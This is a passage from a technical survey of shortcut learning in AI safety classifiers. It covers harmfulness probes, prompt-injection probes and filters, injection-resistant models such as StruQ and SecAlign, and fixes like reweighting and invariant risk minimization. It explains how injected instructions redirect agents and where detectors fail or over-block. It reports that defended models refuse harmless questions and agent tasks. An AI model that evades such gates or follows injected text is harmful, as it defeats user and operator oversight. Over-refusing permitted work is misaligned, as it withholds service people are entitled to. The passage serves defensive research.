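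| Model | AdvBench, harmless version | AdvBench, paraphrased | HarmBench, harmless version | HarmBench, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 76% | 17% | 76% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 4% | 79% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74% | 0.2% | 64% | 0% |

The harmless versions show that these probes don't respond only to what is being asked for. Wang and colleagues conclude that they respond to "instructional patterns", meaning the way a request is phrased. The paraphrases are weaker evidence for this, because they also fix odd phrases like "a bread". The probes may also classify the paraphrases as harmless just because they are unfamiliar, since the same kind of probe classified most prompts in new collections as harmless, including the harmful ones. Separating these explanations would require paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way and checking whether the probes still catch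 them.

Wang and colleagues also report that probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, and they attribute this to trigger words such as "kill". But "How to kill a Python process" also has the same form as "How to make a bomb", so we can't tell from this result whether the word or the form set off the probes. Either way, the probes block far more safe text than WildGuard, for which only 1.6% of the XSTest prompts it blocked were safe.

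#### How much is due to narrow training data?

With only one harmful and one harmless source, the source perfectly predicts the label, so the failures might come from this design and not from probes in general. Fomin trained probes on many data sets at once, using the same Llama model. When he left AdvBench out of training, his probe caught 91% of it, compared with 42% for the better of Wang and colleagues' two probes. For HarmBench, the figures were 43% and 29%. The classifiers and the harmless data also differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that broader data solves much of the problem for AdvBench and rather little of it for HarmBench. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports that larger training sets also narrowed the gap between familiar and held-out settings for probes that detect injected instructions.

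It is also uncertain whether shortcuts explain the remaining gap. Fomin trained a second probe on features from a sparse autoencoder and checked how each feature's weight changed when he left out one data set at a time. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost at least half their weight when a particular data set was left out, and he labeled those as shortcuts. But removing all 14 changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated for them. He therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

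Part of the problem may be where a probe reads its activations. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in every collection, including AdvBench and HarmBench. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify the input, then read the activations at the end of that instruction. On data sets not used in training, this raised the average AUC by 3.8 points for a Llama model, 3.2 for a Gemma model and 0.6 for a Qwen model that was already near the maximum. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". The improvement therefore seems to come from making the model classify the input, whatever the labels mean, and David and Fomin don't claim that their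 probes detect harmfulness itself.

### Position and formatting in probes for injected instructions

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will process, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. Gates for agents look for such instructions in tool outputs. In a study with closely matched controls, *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained probes on six open models using AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office work, Slack and travel booking.

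The usual evaluation compares the moment after an agent has read an injection with other moments in the same attacked runs. On this comparison, the probes reached an AUC of 0.97 to 1.00 in applications they had been trained on. But a classifier with no access to the wording or the model's activations reached 0.96 to 0.98 using only seven numbers, such as how many messages there had been and how long the latest tool output was. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) had already warned of this problem in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, after testing probes on one agent that works with images and text.

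Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with three harmless texts at the same point in the same task. The first, a "clean twin", was the conversation without the injection, and in most pairs nothing else differed. The second, a "look-alike", kept the injection's formatted block but contained a harmless notice. The third contained a harmless instruction to a human, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. At the default threshold of 50%, the usual probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins, 98% of the look-alikes and 90% of the harmless instructions.

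Since the clean twins occur at the same point as the attacks, these false alarms can't come from the injection. The probes also responded to the injection, scoring attacks above their clean twins with an AUC of 0.87, well above chance. The shortcut's main harm is therefore that safe text is blocked or, in a two-stage system, unnecessarily checked again. At the default threshold, with attacks in 1% of tool outputs, the usual probes would send about 315,000 of every million outputs to the second stage.

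A stricter threshold hides much of this problem. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold so that 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications raised an alarm, the probes flagged 22% of the look-alikes and still caught 79% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. The problem isn't limited to probes, since a simple word-based filter trained on the same data, with no information about position, flagged 81% of the look-alikes at the default threshold. These figures all come from a single benchmark that places injections at predictable points, and real traffic may offer different cues.

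### Trigger words in prompt-injection filters

Many stand-alone filters for prompt injection take only the text as input. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) presents NotInject, the best-known test of whether such filters flag harmless text because it contains trigger words. Li and Liu picked out words that rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in harmless prompts, and a language model and three people with security expertise narrowed the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences with one, two or three of these words, 113 sentences for each number, and people checked that they were safe. The filter ProtectAIv2 flagged a similar harmless question, "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?"

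ProtectAIv2 wrongly flagged 24% of the sentences with one trigger word, 52% of those with two and 54% of those with three. Some of the increase could come from technical subject matter rather than the additional trigger words, because the three groups contain different sentences on different topics. Only 16 of the one-word sentences are technical queries, compared with 41 of the three-word ones.

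Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, came closer to isolating the effect of the trigger words by deleting them. They ran five filters on the 113 sentences containing three trigger words, with and without those words, and on a separate mixture of almost 4,000 ordinary safe prompts. All the prompts are harmless, so every figure below is a false-positive rate.

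| Filter | Ordinary safe prompts | Three trigger words | Same sentences, words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The first two columns differ by about 40 points for ProtectAIv2 and 49 for LakeraGuard, but they cover different prompts, so trigger words may not explain the whole gap. The last column shows the effect of deleting those words. For ProtectAIv2, deletion removes 30 of the 40 points, which is good evidence of a keyword shortcut. For LakeraGuard, it removes only 11 of the 49, so something else about the sentences must account for most of the gap. Deepset flags nearly all of the sentences with or without the words, but it also flags two thirds of ordinary prompts, so it is too strict in general and its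 sensitivity to these words hardly matters.

Deleting three words can also leave a broken sentence, and a filter may respond to the broken wording. Li and colleagues describe a control for inserting trigger words, the opposite operation, in which they insert a random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech instead. They state that these terms do not raise refusals the way trigger words do, but give no figures for them.

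LakeraGuard's results also differ between studies. It wrongly flagged 20% of the three-word sentences in Li and Liu's test and 58.5% in the later one, while ProtectAIv2 had the same rate in both. LakeraGuard is a commercial service, so its operator may have changed the model or settings between the two tests.

A filter with a low false-positive rate on NotInject can still miss most injections. Llama Guard 3 flagged almost none of the sentences in Li and Liu's test, but it caught only 28% of real injections because it mainly detects harmful content. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports similarly low false-positive rates for other guard models. WildGuard flagged 2.7% of sentences with three trigger words, and Qwen3Guard flagged 3.5%. Granite's rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three. Trigger words are thus a serious problem for some injection filters but a small one for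 many general guard models. Li and Liu also reduced the problem in their own filter by retraining it on harmless sentences containing such words.

NotInject measures only blocked safe text. It can't show whether a filter that relies on words like "ignore" also misses injections that avoid them.

### Models trained to resist injected instructions

Some developers train the language model itself to resist injections instead of putting a filter in front of it. Although this doesn't create a separate safety gate, the training data has similar regularities. For example, the attack usually comes late in the prompt. StruQ, one such method, divides the prompt into marked fields and teaches the model to follow instructions in one field and ignore those in the data field. SecAlign builds on this by training the model to prefer desirable answers over undesirable ones.

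To test for a position shortcut, Li and colleagues put two unrelated, harmless questions into one prompt and asked for both answers. The table shows how often each defended model gave no usable answer to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Model and defence | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
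| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The undefended models left at most 4% of the questions unanswered, but they were given the questions one at a time. A further test with five questions per prompt is a better control. Undefended Mistral kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version often stopped answering from the second question on.

The 90% for Llama is weaker evidence of a position shortcut than the 62% and 90% for Mistral. Llama's prompts put the second question in a separate "input" field, the kind of place where these defences teach a model to ignore instructions. The model may therefore have been doing what it was trained to do, even though the prompt told it to answer both questions. Mistral's prompts put both questions in the same field. Li and colleagues also counted every response without an identifiable answer as a "refusal", including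 empty and badly formatted ones. A general inability to format answers can't explain the pattern, though, because the same models nearly always answered the first question.

Trigger words had much less effect on these models than on the worst filters. When Li and colleagues asked them to classify NotInject sentences containing three trigger words, Llama with SecAlign wrongly flagged 15.9%, compared with 7.1% for undefended Llama. Mistral with SecAlign flagged none, and undefended Mistral flagged 2.7%. The increases of 40 to 50 points that the paper highlights come from ProtectAIv2 and LakeraGuard.

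The third proposed shortcut concerns topics. Li and colleagues argue that the defended models do worse on subjects missing from their defence training, citing lower average accuracy on MMLU and two other tests of reasoning. Mistral's average fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and to 10.1% with SecAlign. The paper describes this as a test with single questions, but five of its six averages equal those of the position test, where many losses came from unanswered second questions. The first questions in the two-question prompts give a better estimate of the general loss. On MMLU, accuracy on these questions fell from 68% to 60% or 55% for Llama and from about 46% to 30% or 31% for Mistral, depending on the defence. The defences evidently reduced some ability, but without a comparison with familiar topics, these data can't show that unfamiliar topics are the reason.

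*The Autonomy Tax* found that the damage can be worse when such models act as agents. On 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, undefended Llama and Mistral produced a valid first action at least 97% of the time. The rate fell to about 23% with StruQ, mostly because of malformed output, and to about 53% with SecAlign, because of refusals. The agents had not yet received any tool output, so suspicious words in it could not have caused these failures.

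The same paper tested the models on attacks written to avoid obvious keywords and on harmless technical texts containing words such as "bypass" and "override". Undefended Llama 3 refused 83% of the attacks and none of the harmless texts. With StruQ, it refused 37% of the attacks and 71% of the harmless texts, as one would expect of a model that relies on keywords. A later version of SecAlign from Meta, on Llama 3.1, refused 68% of a different mix of attacks and almost no harmless texts, and its first action was valid in 95% of the agent tasks. Training a model to resist injections therefore doesn't have to cause failures on the scale seen with StruQ.

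## Adjusting for confounders

Once an audit shows that a classifier uses a shortcut, the developer can try to remove the shortcut by adjusting for confounders. This method works with the examples the developer already has, but it needs one more fact about each, such as its source or whether it contains the spurious cue. It comes from causal inference, where researchers use it to estimate, for example, how kidney disease affects mortality when age influences both.

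### The backdoor adjustment

Suppose that half of the 1,000 prompts in the running example come from security testers and half from a public forum. Among the testers' prompts, 90% are harmful and 87.5% are imperatives. Among the forum's prompts, 10% are harmful and 12.5% are imperatives. Within each source, imperatives are no more likely to be harmful than questions. Pooling the two sources still gives the proportions in the original table, where 80% of imperatives are harmful.

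The backdoor adjustment compares prompts only within a source and then averages over the sources:

P(harmful | do(imperative)) = Σ_z P(harmful | imperative, z) · P(z) = 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.5

Here z is the source of a prompt, and P(z) is that source's share of all prompts. Splitting the data by z is called stratification. The unadjusted figure is 80% because testers' prompts, which make up 87.5% of the imperatives, dominate the average.

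The formula is valid if z meets the backdoor criterion. This means z must block every path between form and label that starts with an arrow into the form, and z must not be an effect of the form. The source meets both conditions. A flag set by an earlier gate would not, because it depends on the text, and adjusting for it would also remove some of the content's information about harm. Landeiro and Culotta likewise stress in *Robust Text Classification Under Confounding Shift* that developers should control only for confounders.

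The same two researchers had adapted the formula to text classifiers in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2016). During training, the classifier receives the confounder as an additional input. When it classifies a new text, it computes one prediction for each possible value of the confounder and averages them:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) · p(z)

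The additional input already accounts for the difference between sources, so words that only reveal the source are less useful to the classifier. In one setting, accuracy rose from 60% to 81%.

Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) tested backdoor adjustment on clinical notes from two institutions in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*. The classifier detected documented drug abuse, which occurred in 50% of the training notes from one institution and 20% from the other. They varied these rates in the test data. With single words as features, the adjusted classifier's area under the precision-recall curve stayed between 0.90 and 0.94, while the ordinary classifier's ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. The adjusted classifier scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher when the difference between the institutions reversed, but 0.01 to 0.02 lower when the difference grew.

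These experiments used logistic regression on words or fixed embeddings. A language model may respond less to the additional input, because it can often infer the source from the text and nothing forces it to use the input instead. Ding and colleagues reduced this problem in their small classifier by multiplying the source feature by 10, which makes it easier to rely on that feature than on the words.

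### Weighting and balancing

A developer can also leave the classifier as it is and change how much each example counts. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, give the weight for an example with label y and cue z as

w(y, z) = P(y) · P(z) / P(y, z)

This is the frequency the combination would have if label and cue were unrelated, divided by its actual frequency. In the running example, it is 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625 for the large cells and 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5 for the small ones.

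| | Prompts | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful imperatives | 400 | 0.625 | 250 |
| Harmful questions | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Safe imperatives | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Safe questions | 400 | 0.625 | 250 |

After weighting, 250 of 500 imperatives are harmful, so the harmful share falls from 80% to 50%. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) derives a similar weight from inverse probability weighting, which corrects for some groups being more likely to appear in a sample than others. Its weight is 1 / (K · p(z | y)), where K is the number of cue values. This also gives 0.625 and 2.5 here, but the two formulas give different weights when one cue value is more common overall.

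Weighting changes which classifier has the lowest loss. Before weighting, the classifier whose estimate of intent is 75% accurate gave the same verdicts as "block every imperative". On the weighted data, sentence form doesn't help predict the correct verdict, so the classifier follows its estimate of intent and is correct for 75% of prompts in every cell. Average accuracy on the original data drops from 80% to 75%, while accuracy in the worst cells rises from 0% to 75%.

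Weighting may have a bigger drawback for an operator who needs a low false-positive rate. On data like the training set, the gate with a 90% accurate estimate of intent and a 90% threshold caught 72% of harmful prompts and blocked only 2% of safe ones. After weighting, its score is either 90% or 10% regardless of the prompt's form, so at a 50% threshold it catches 90% of harmful prompts but blocks 10% of safe ones. No threshold now gives a 2% false-positive rate, because that rate depended on the shortcut. The operator would need a better estimate of intent to reach it again.

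The developer can weight examples by source instead of by cue. With the two sources above, common combinations of source and label get a weight of 0.56 and rare ones get a weight of 5. This removes the correlation between harm and every habit that comes from the source, including habits nobody has listed, whereas weighting by sentence form removes only the correlation between harm and sentence form.

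Balancing the groups has the same aim as weighting. The developer can reduce every cell to 100 prompts or include each prompt in the small cells four times. Balancing only the labels would change nothing here because there are already 500 harmful and 500 safe prompts. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a paper on a software library for data from several sources, describes an earlier finding that discarding majority examples worked in models with very many parameters, while upweighting the minority failed. This is probably because such models can fit every training example almost perfectly, and a weight has little effect when it multiplies a loss near zero.

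### Protecting the worst group

Instead of fixing the weights in advance, a developer can minimize the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

min over f of max over g of (average loss of f in group g)

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) divides the training data into groups, one for each combination of label and cue, and concentrates on groups that are hard to classify as well as small ones. Researchers usually judge the result by worst-group accuracy, which *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) defines as the lowest accuracy over all groups.

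All of this requires knowing each example's group. When the groups are unknown, some methods infer them from a classifier's errors. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary classifier, then gives more weight to the examples it got wrong. Zhou and Zhu similarly treat misclassified examples as the small groups within each label. But errors also include mislabeled examples, and a classifier that fits its training data well makes few errors to learn from. Ravuru and Srivastava excluded Just Train Twice from their CivilComments tests because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the examples. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) instead weights every example based on how well it matches a reference distribution. Among methods that use group labels only for validation data, it had the best worst-group accuracy on three image data sets but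 was only competitive on CivilComments.

Worst-group accuracy is also a partial measure of security. An opponent who can choose only between a command and a question will pick the form that the gate handles worse, so the gate's error rate in that group is the opponent's success rate. But the theory of adjustment assumes that only the frequency of a cue changes, while the distribution of texts with a given label and cue stays the same. An opponent who can choose any wording need not satisfy this assumption. The experiments on adjustment test changes in cue frequency and do not include an opponent who searches for new wordings.

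### Which block rates should be equal

A developer can also add a term to the training loss that penalizes the gate when its scores depend on the cue. The right independence condition depends on how the data arose, and Veitch and colleagues distinguish three cases.

| Origin of the data | Where imperatives and questions should have equal block rates |
|---|---|
| People or models wrote texts for a given label | Among harmful prompts, and separately among safe ones |
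| Readers labeled existing texts, and a common cause links cue and label | Among all prompts together |
| Readers labeled existing texts, and selection links cue and label | Among harmful prompts, and separately among safe ones |

The selection case also requires that the cue has no real bearing on the label.

Much gate data is text written to fit a given label. MNLI was made the same way, with writers composing a sentence to match a label. For CivilComments, by contrast, people rated existing comments. Many pipelines combine the two approaches by generating text for a given label and then having a second model correct the label. If the second model changes few labels, treating the data as written to fit its labels is probably the better approximation.

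The penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. To equalize block rates across all prompts, the developer uses the marginal penalty, which is the distance between the scores of imperatives and those of questions. The conditional penalty computes this distance separately within harmful prompts and within safe prompts, then adds the two.

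Veitch and colleagues tested conditional and marginal penalties on product reviews. In one experiment, they treated the star rating as the cause of the text and created an irrelevant cue by altering common words, such as changing "the" to "thexxxxx". Changing the cue altered 1.4% of BERT's predictions with the best conditional penalty and 2.8% with the best marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also reduced accuracy. In another experiment, where the product category was the label and influenced the text, the marginal penalty made BERT more sensitive to the cue than no penalty. The marginal penalty gave the best results under a distribution shift when the label was helpfulness votes, which the text influences because readers vote after reading a review.

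On MNLI, with negation as the cue, the conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy with little effect on average accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not help. Either penalty is useless if it is too strong, because a classifier that gives every text the same label satisfies both conditions but has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

Whether balancing works also depends on how the data was generated. Schrouff and colleagues tested the case where the label generates the input. They used images of digits with a strip of red or blue noise whose color usually matched the label. When the color no longer matched, a network trained on the original data classified 72% of images correctly overall and 38% in the worst group. Training on balanced data raised these figures to 88% and 84%.

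For reader-labeled data, Schrouff and colleagues predicted helpfulness votes from reviews containing an artificial cue. Balancing raised accuracy on data without the correlation only from 56% to 58%, although accuracy on the worst group rose from 9% to 40%. Balancing can even interfere with the marginal penalty. In reader-labeled data the label depends on the text, so weighting by the label changes which texts go with which cue. The relevant part of the text then becomes correlated with the cue, and the penalty removes useful information. They therefore recommend applying the penalty to the original data when labels come from readers.

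### Retraining the last layer

Retraining a whole classifier on balanced data takes a lot of compute, and the smallest groups may have too few examples. Deep feature reweighting avoids this by retraining only the last layer, which combines the model's internal features into a verdict. In the procedure that *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes, the developer trains a classifier in the ordinary way, builds a smaller data set with groups of equal size, and then retrains the last layer on it. The method assumes that ordinary training has already produced features for the real task but given them too little weight.

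*UNMASK* sorts the examples into groups by label and by whether each verified cue is present. For each cue, Ravuru and Srivastava sampled the same number of examples from each group, then pooled the samples and retrained the last layer of BERT on them. They measured worst-group accuracy on CivilComments over 16 groups, one for each combination of the two labels and eight human-annotated identities. The table compares their cues with simpler lists under the same retraining procedure.

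| Cues used to form the groups | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Ten words by mutual information | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o's suggestions, untested | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| Words by mutual information, after statistical tests | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| *UNMASK* | 71.8% | 91.0% |

Under ordinary training, BERT did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, missing about 41% of them. With the groups from *UNMASK*, its worst-group accuracy rose by 12.9 points and its average accuracy fell by 1.6. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7% to 72.1%. An earlier study reached 70.1% with groups labeled by hand, so the programs seem to be an adequate substitute for hand labeling.

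Some of this gain may come from balancing the labels rather than from reducing reliance on shortcuts. With equal groups, half of the retraining examples are toxic, while toxic comments are a small minority of CivilComments. That alone makes a classifier flag more comments, as lowering its threshold would. But every list in the table balances the labels in the same way, and *UNMASK* still did 3.7 to 7 points better than the others. The choice of cues therefore seems to matter, although the results for the two weakest lists varied considerably between training runs.

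The same cues can also make a classifier miss more toxic text. In a method called product of experts, a small model predicts the label from the cues alone. During training, the developer combines its output with the main model's, so the main model gains little by learning what the cues already predict. With the cues from *UNMASK*, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 66.0%, compared with 69.3% for the ten words chosen by mutual information. For all eight identities, BERT with the *UNMASK* cues was more accurate on non-toxic comments than the average for the three simpler lists, by up to 6.1 points, but less accurate on toxic comments, by up to 5.9 points. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to stronger suppression of the link between identity and toxicity. A safety gate with this pattern of errors would raise fewer false alarms about people who mention their religion or race, but would miss more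 attacks on them.

On MNLI, last-layer retraining lowered BERT's accuracy in the worst group, neutral pairs with a negation, from 62% with ordinary training to 38%. The group has only 87 examples, so the drop is about 21 of them, but ordinary training scored far higher on average over three runs. Ravuru and Srivastava think a last layer cannot separate cues spread across three labels. Retraining all layers on the same groups raised accuracy to 69%, and product of experts with inverse probability weights raised it to 73%. On CivilComments, adding those weights to product of experts didn't help. No method was best on both tasks, so a developer has to compare several on the gate's own data.

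Even successful retraining may leave part of the shortcut in place. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated their editing test after last-layer retraining and found that the average effect of removing a cue had fallen by 62%.

### Subtracting the shortcut at prediction time

A developer who can't retrain a gate can try to correct its output. Tasawong and colleagues did this for WildGuard with counterfactual inference, which estimates the verdict that the keywords alone would produce and subtracts it. They shuffled the words of each prompt to destroy its meaning while keeping the keywords, ran the gate on the shuffled version and computed

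corrected score = f(x) − α · λ · f(shuffled x)

Here f is the gate's output before it is converted to a probability, λ depends on the share of keywords in the prompt, and α sets the strength of the correction. The researchers corrected for harm-associated and safe-associated words separately and averaged the results over six benchmarks. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the gate catches.

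| Correction | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 69.2% |
| Harm-associated words, α = 1 | 86.3% | 75.0% |
| Safe-associated words, α = 1 | 95.0% | 65.1% |

Correcting for harm-associated words increased the share of missed harmful prompts from 6.4% to 13.7%, but a larger share of the blocked prompts were harmful. Raising the threshold also tends to increase precision and reduce recall, so F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is a more informative measure of the correction. F1 rose from 79.6% to at most 80.8%, at intermediate correction strengths. When correcting for safe-associated words, F1 fell steadily to 77.2%.

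These small gains are not surprising, because shuffling keeps some of the relevant information. The shuffled words of "How do I build a bomb?" still include "bomb", and the correction subtracts the effect of that word too. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that developers should address shortcuts during training.

### Missing, rare and mislabeled groups

Weighting doesn't work when a cell is empty. If the running example had no harmful questions at all, the formula would divide by zero, and repeating prompts or discarding them from other cells wouldn't produce any. The data would then lack overlap and give no evidence of how a harmful question differs from a safe one. Veitch and colleagues' proof that ignoring the cue gives the best worst-case performance also requires overlap. Adding the source as an input to the classifier hides the problem, because the classifier still returns a number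 for the missing combination, based on its assumptions rather than on any example.

Empty cells are common in safety data. Most of the data sets that Fomin examined have only one label, so a developer can't adjust for the source in them. WildGuard's data set, WildGuardMix, has an empty cell involving refusals. The only remedy is to collect or write the missing examples.

A nearly empty cell makes the result unstable. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures this by giving the number of equally weighted examples that would have about the same precision. It is 640 for the 1,000 prompts in the running example. If the small cells had 10 prompts each instead of 100, and the large ones 490, each prompt in the small cells would get a weight of 25 and the effective sample size would be 78. A few mislabeled prompts in a small cell could then change the gate noticeably.

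Adjusting for many cues at once divides the data into many groups. Ten yes-or-no cues and two labels make 2,048 combinations, and most would have few or no examples in an ordinary data set. *UNMASK* avoids this by balancing each cue separately and pooling the results, but combinations of cues may still be related to the label.

Even infrequent errors in recording the cue can weaken the adjustment substantially. If the program that detects imperatives is wrong for one prompt in ten, regardless of the label, weights computed from its output reduce the harmful share among true imperatives from 80% to only 64%, instead of 50%. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, studied this problem by predicting traits of Twitter users, such as location, with gender as the confounder. With correct gender labels, backdoor adjustment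 raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.85 on test data where gender was only weakly related to the label. The gain shrank quickly as they added errors to the gender labels. When 20% of these were wrong, F1 also varied about twice as much between test conditions. They proposed dropping examples with uncertain gender labels, or changing some of those labels until their correlation with y matched an estimate of the true one. Developers of gates usually know the source of each example, so this problem is easier to avoid when adjusting for the source than for a cue.

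### Confounders nobody measured, and features that mix with the label

Balancing the data on one cue doesn't stop a classifier from relying on others. Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross to their digit images, with its position also correlated with the label, but balanced only the color of the noise. When neither cue predicted the label, accuracy was 65% overall and 56% in the worst group. Adding the conditional penalty for color lowered accuracy further, to chance in the worst group, probably because the network then relied entirely on the cross. A gate balanced by sentence form could similarly come to rely more on length or tone.

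Balancing can also fail when a feature depends on both the label and the cue. Suppose the phrase "step by step" occurs in every harmful prompt and every imperative, but never in a safe question. After balancing, each of the four groups has 250 prompts, and the phrase occurs in 750 prompts, 500 of which are harmful. A gate that blocks on the phrase is right 75% of the time but blocks every safe imperative. All of its errors are therefore on imperatives, even though sentence form and harm are unrelated in the balanced data. Schrouff and colleagues built images with this structure, and their network's accuracy in the worst group was 0%. The conditional penalty helped considerably in this case because it acts on the classifier's scores rather than on group frequencies.

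### Features that are partly relevant

Forcing a feature's effect to zero is wrong when the feature bears on harm, as the derogatory words that *UNMASK* balances in CivilComments do. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, in *Causal Effect Regularization*, a 2023 paper, propose estimating how much a feature really affects the label and training the classifier to match that. Their penalty for a feature a is the average of

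[ (f(x with a) − f(x without a)) − estimated effect of a ]²

If adding "chlorine gas" to a prompt raises the probability of harm by 30 points on average, the penalty is lowest when the gate's score also rises by 30 points. The target change for sentence form would be about zero. The developer needs texts with and without each feature, but doesn't have to sort the features into relevant and spurious ones.

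The weak point is the estimate of a feature's effect. Kumar and colleagues tested it on features whose true effect is zero, or should be zero in the case of a tweet author's race. The table shows the results for one estimator. The percentages are how often the spurious feature agreed with the attribute it was correlated with. That attribute was the label only for the tweets.

| Data | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
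|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text, confounder recorded | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Synthetic text, confounder not recorded | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Digit images | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Tweets, author's race | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

When the correlation is 80%, as in the running example, the estimate is close to zero if the confounder is recorded and 0.42 if it isn't. With an estimate of 0.42, the penalty would train the classifier to keep much of the shortcut. Stronger correlations increase the error in every row.

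Kumar and colleagues argue that the method can tolerate such errors. They prove that a simple linear classifier trained with it relies more on relevant features than on spurious ones, as long as the relevant features' estimated effects are larger by a sufficient factor. In their experiments with tweets, the method reduced the classifier's dependence on race more than any alternative, with about the same accuracy as ordinary training. But the guarantee doesn't cover data in which the label generates the text, as when harmful prompts are written to order. A developer with such data can't rely on the guarantee, and may do better to decide from the policy which features the gate should be allowed to use.

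## Invariant risk minimization

Weighting by a cue works only if someone has thought of that cue, and weighting by source doesn't remove any shortcut that exists within every source. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) targets such shortcuts. It requires the source of each example but not a list of cues.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea and illustrates it with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture, so a classifier learns that green means cow and then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture, and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and green varies by country, while the link between cows and their shape doesn't. Developers usually shuffle all their data together before training, which discards the information about what varies. Invariant risk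 minimization (IRM) keeps the training data divided into environments, such as separate sources or generators, across which the strength of the shortcut differs. It then penalizes the classifier for using features whose relation to the label changes between environments.

### A shortcut of varying strength

Suppose two language models each wrote 500 of the 1,000 prompts in the running example, and the first model followed the pattern of harmful commands and safe questions more closely than the second.

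| | Imperative | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Source A, harmful | 225 | 25 |
| Source A, safe | 25 | 225 |
| Source B, harmful | 175 | 75 |
| Source B, safe | 75 | 175 |

The totals are the same as before, but sentence form agrees with the label for 90% of the prompts in source A and 70% in source B. A classifier that adds up evidence does so in log-odds. With equal numbers of harmful and safe prompts, the best weight for a feature that is right with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which for sentence form is 2.20 in source A and 0.85 in source B. The pooled data give 1.39, or an 80% chance of harm for every imperative, which is too low for source A and too high for source B.

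By contrast, an estimate of intent that is right for 80% of the prompts in each source has a best weight of 1.39 in both. Form and intent therefore look equally useful in the pooled data, and the difference between them appears only when the sources are examined separately.

Ordinary training (ERM) would give form and intent a weight of 1.39 each, because using both lowers the average log loss from 0.50 with intent alone to 0.37. These equal weights cancel when form and intent point in opposite directions. If the gate's output is random in those cases, its accuracy on the training prompts is 80%, the same as with intent alone. If form agrees with the label only 10% of the time for new users, the gate's accuracy falls to 45%, while a gate that uses only intent stays at 80%.

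Training to minimize loss on the worse of the two sources wouldn't solve this. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that minimizing the highest loss among the training environments amounts to minimizing some weighted average of their losses. When form is the only feature, any mixture of sources A and B gives it a weight between 0.85 and 2.20, so the classifier would still rely on it.

### The two-level objective and the penalty

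IRM splits the classifier into two parts. The first, Φ, turns a text into features, and the second, w, turns the features into a verdict. Training solves

minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: for every environment e, no other w̄ makes Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) smaller

The index e runs over the training environments, Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means that w acts on the output of Φ. The first line is ordinary training. The second requires that refitting w on any single source, with Φ fixed, would not lower the loss on that source. This condition fails if Φ outputs the sentence form, because refitting on source A would raise the weight to 2.20, but it holds if Φ outputs the estimate of intent, because refitting changes nothing.

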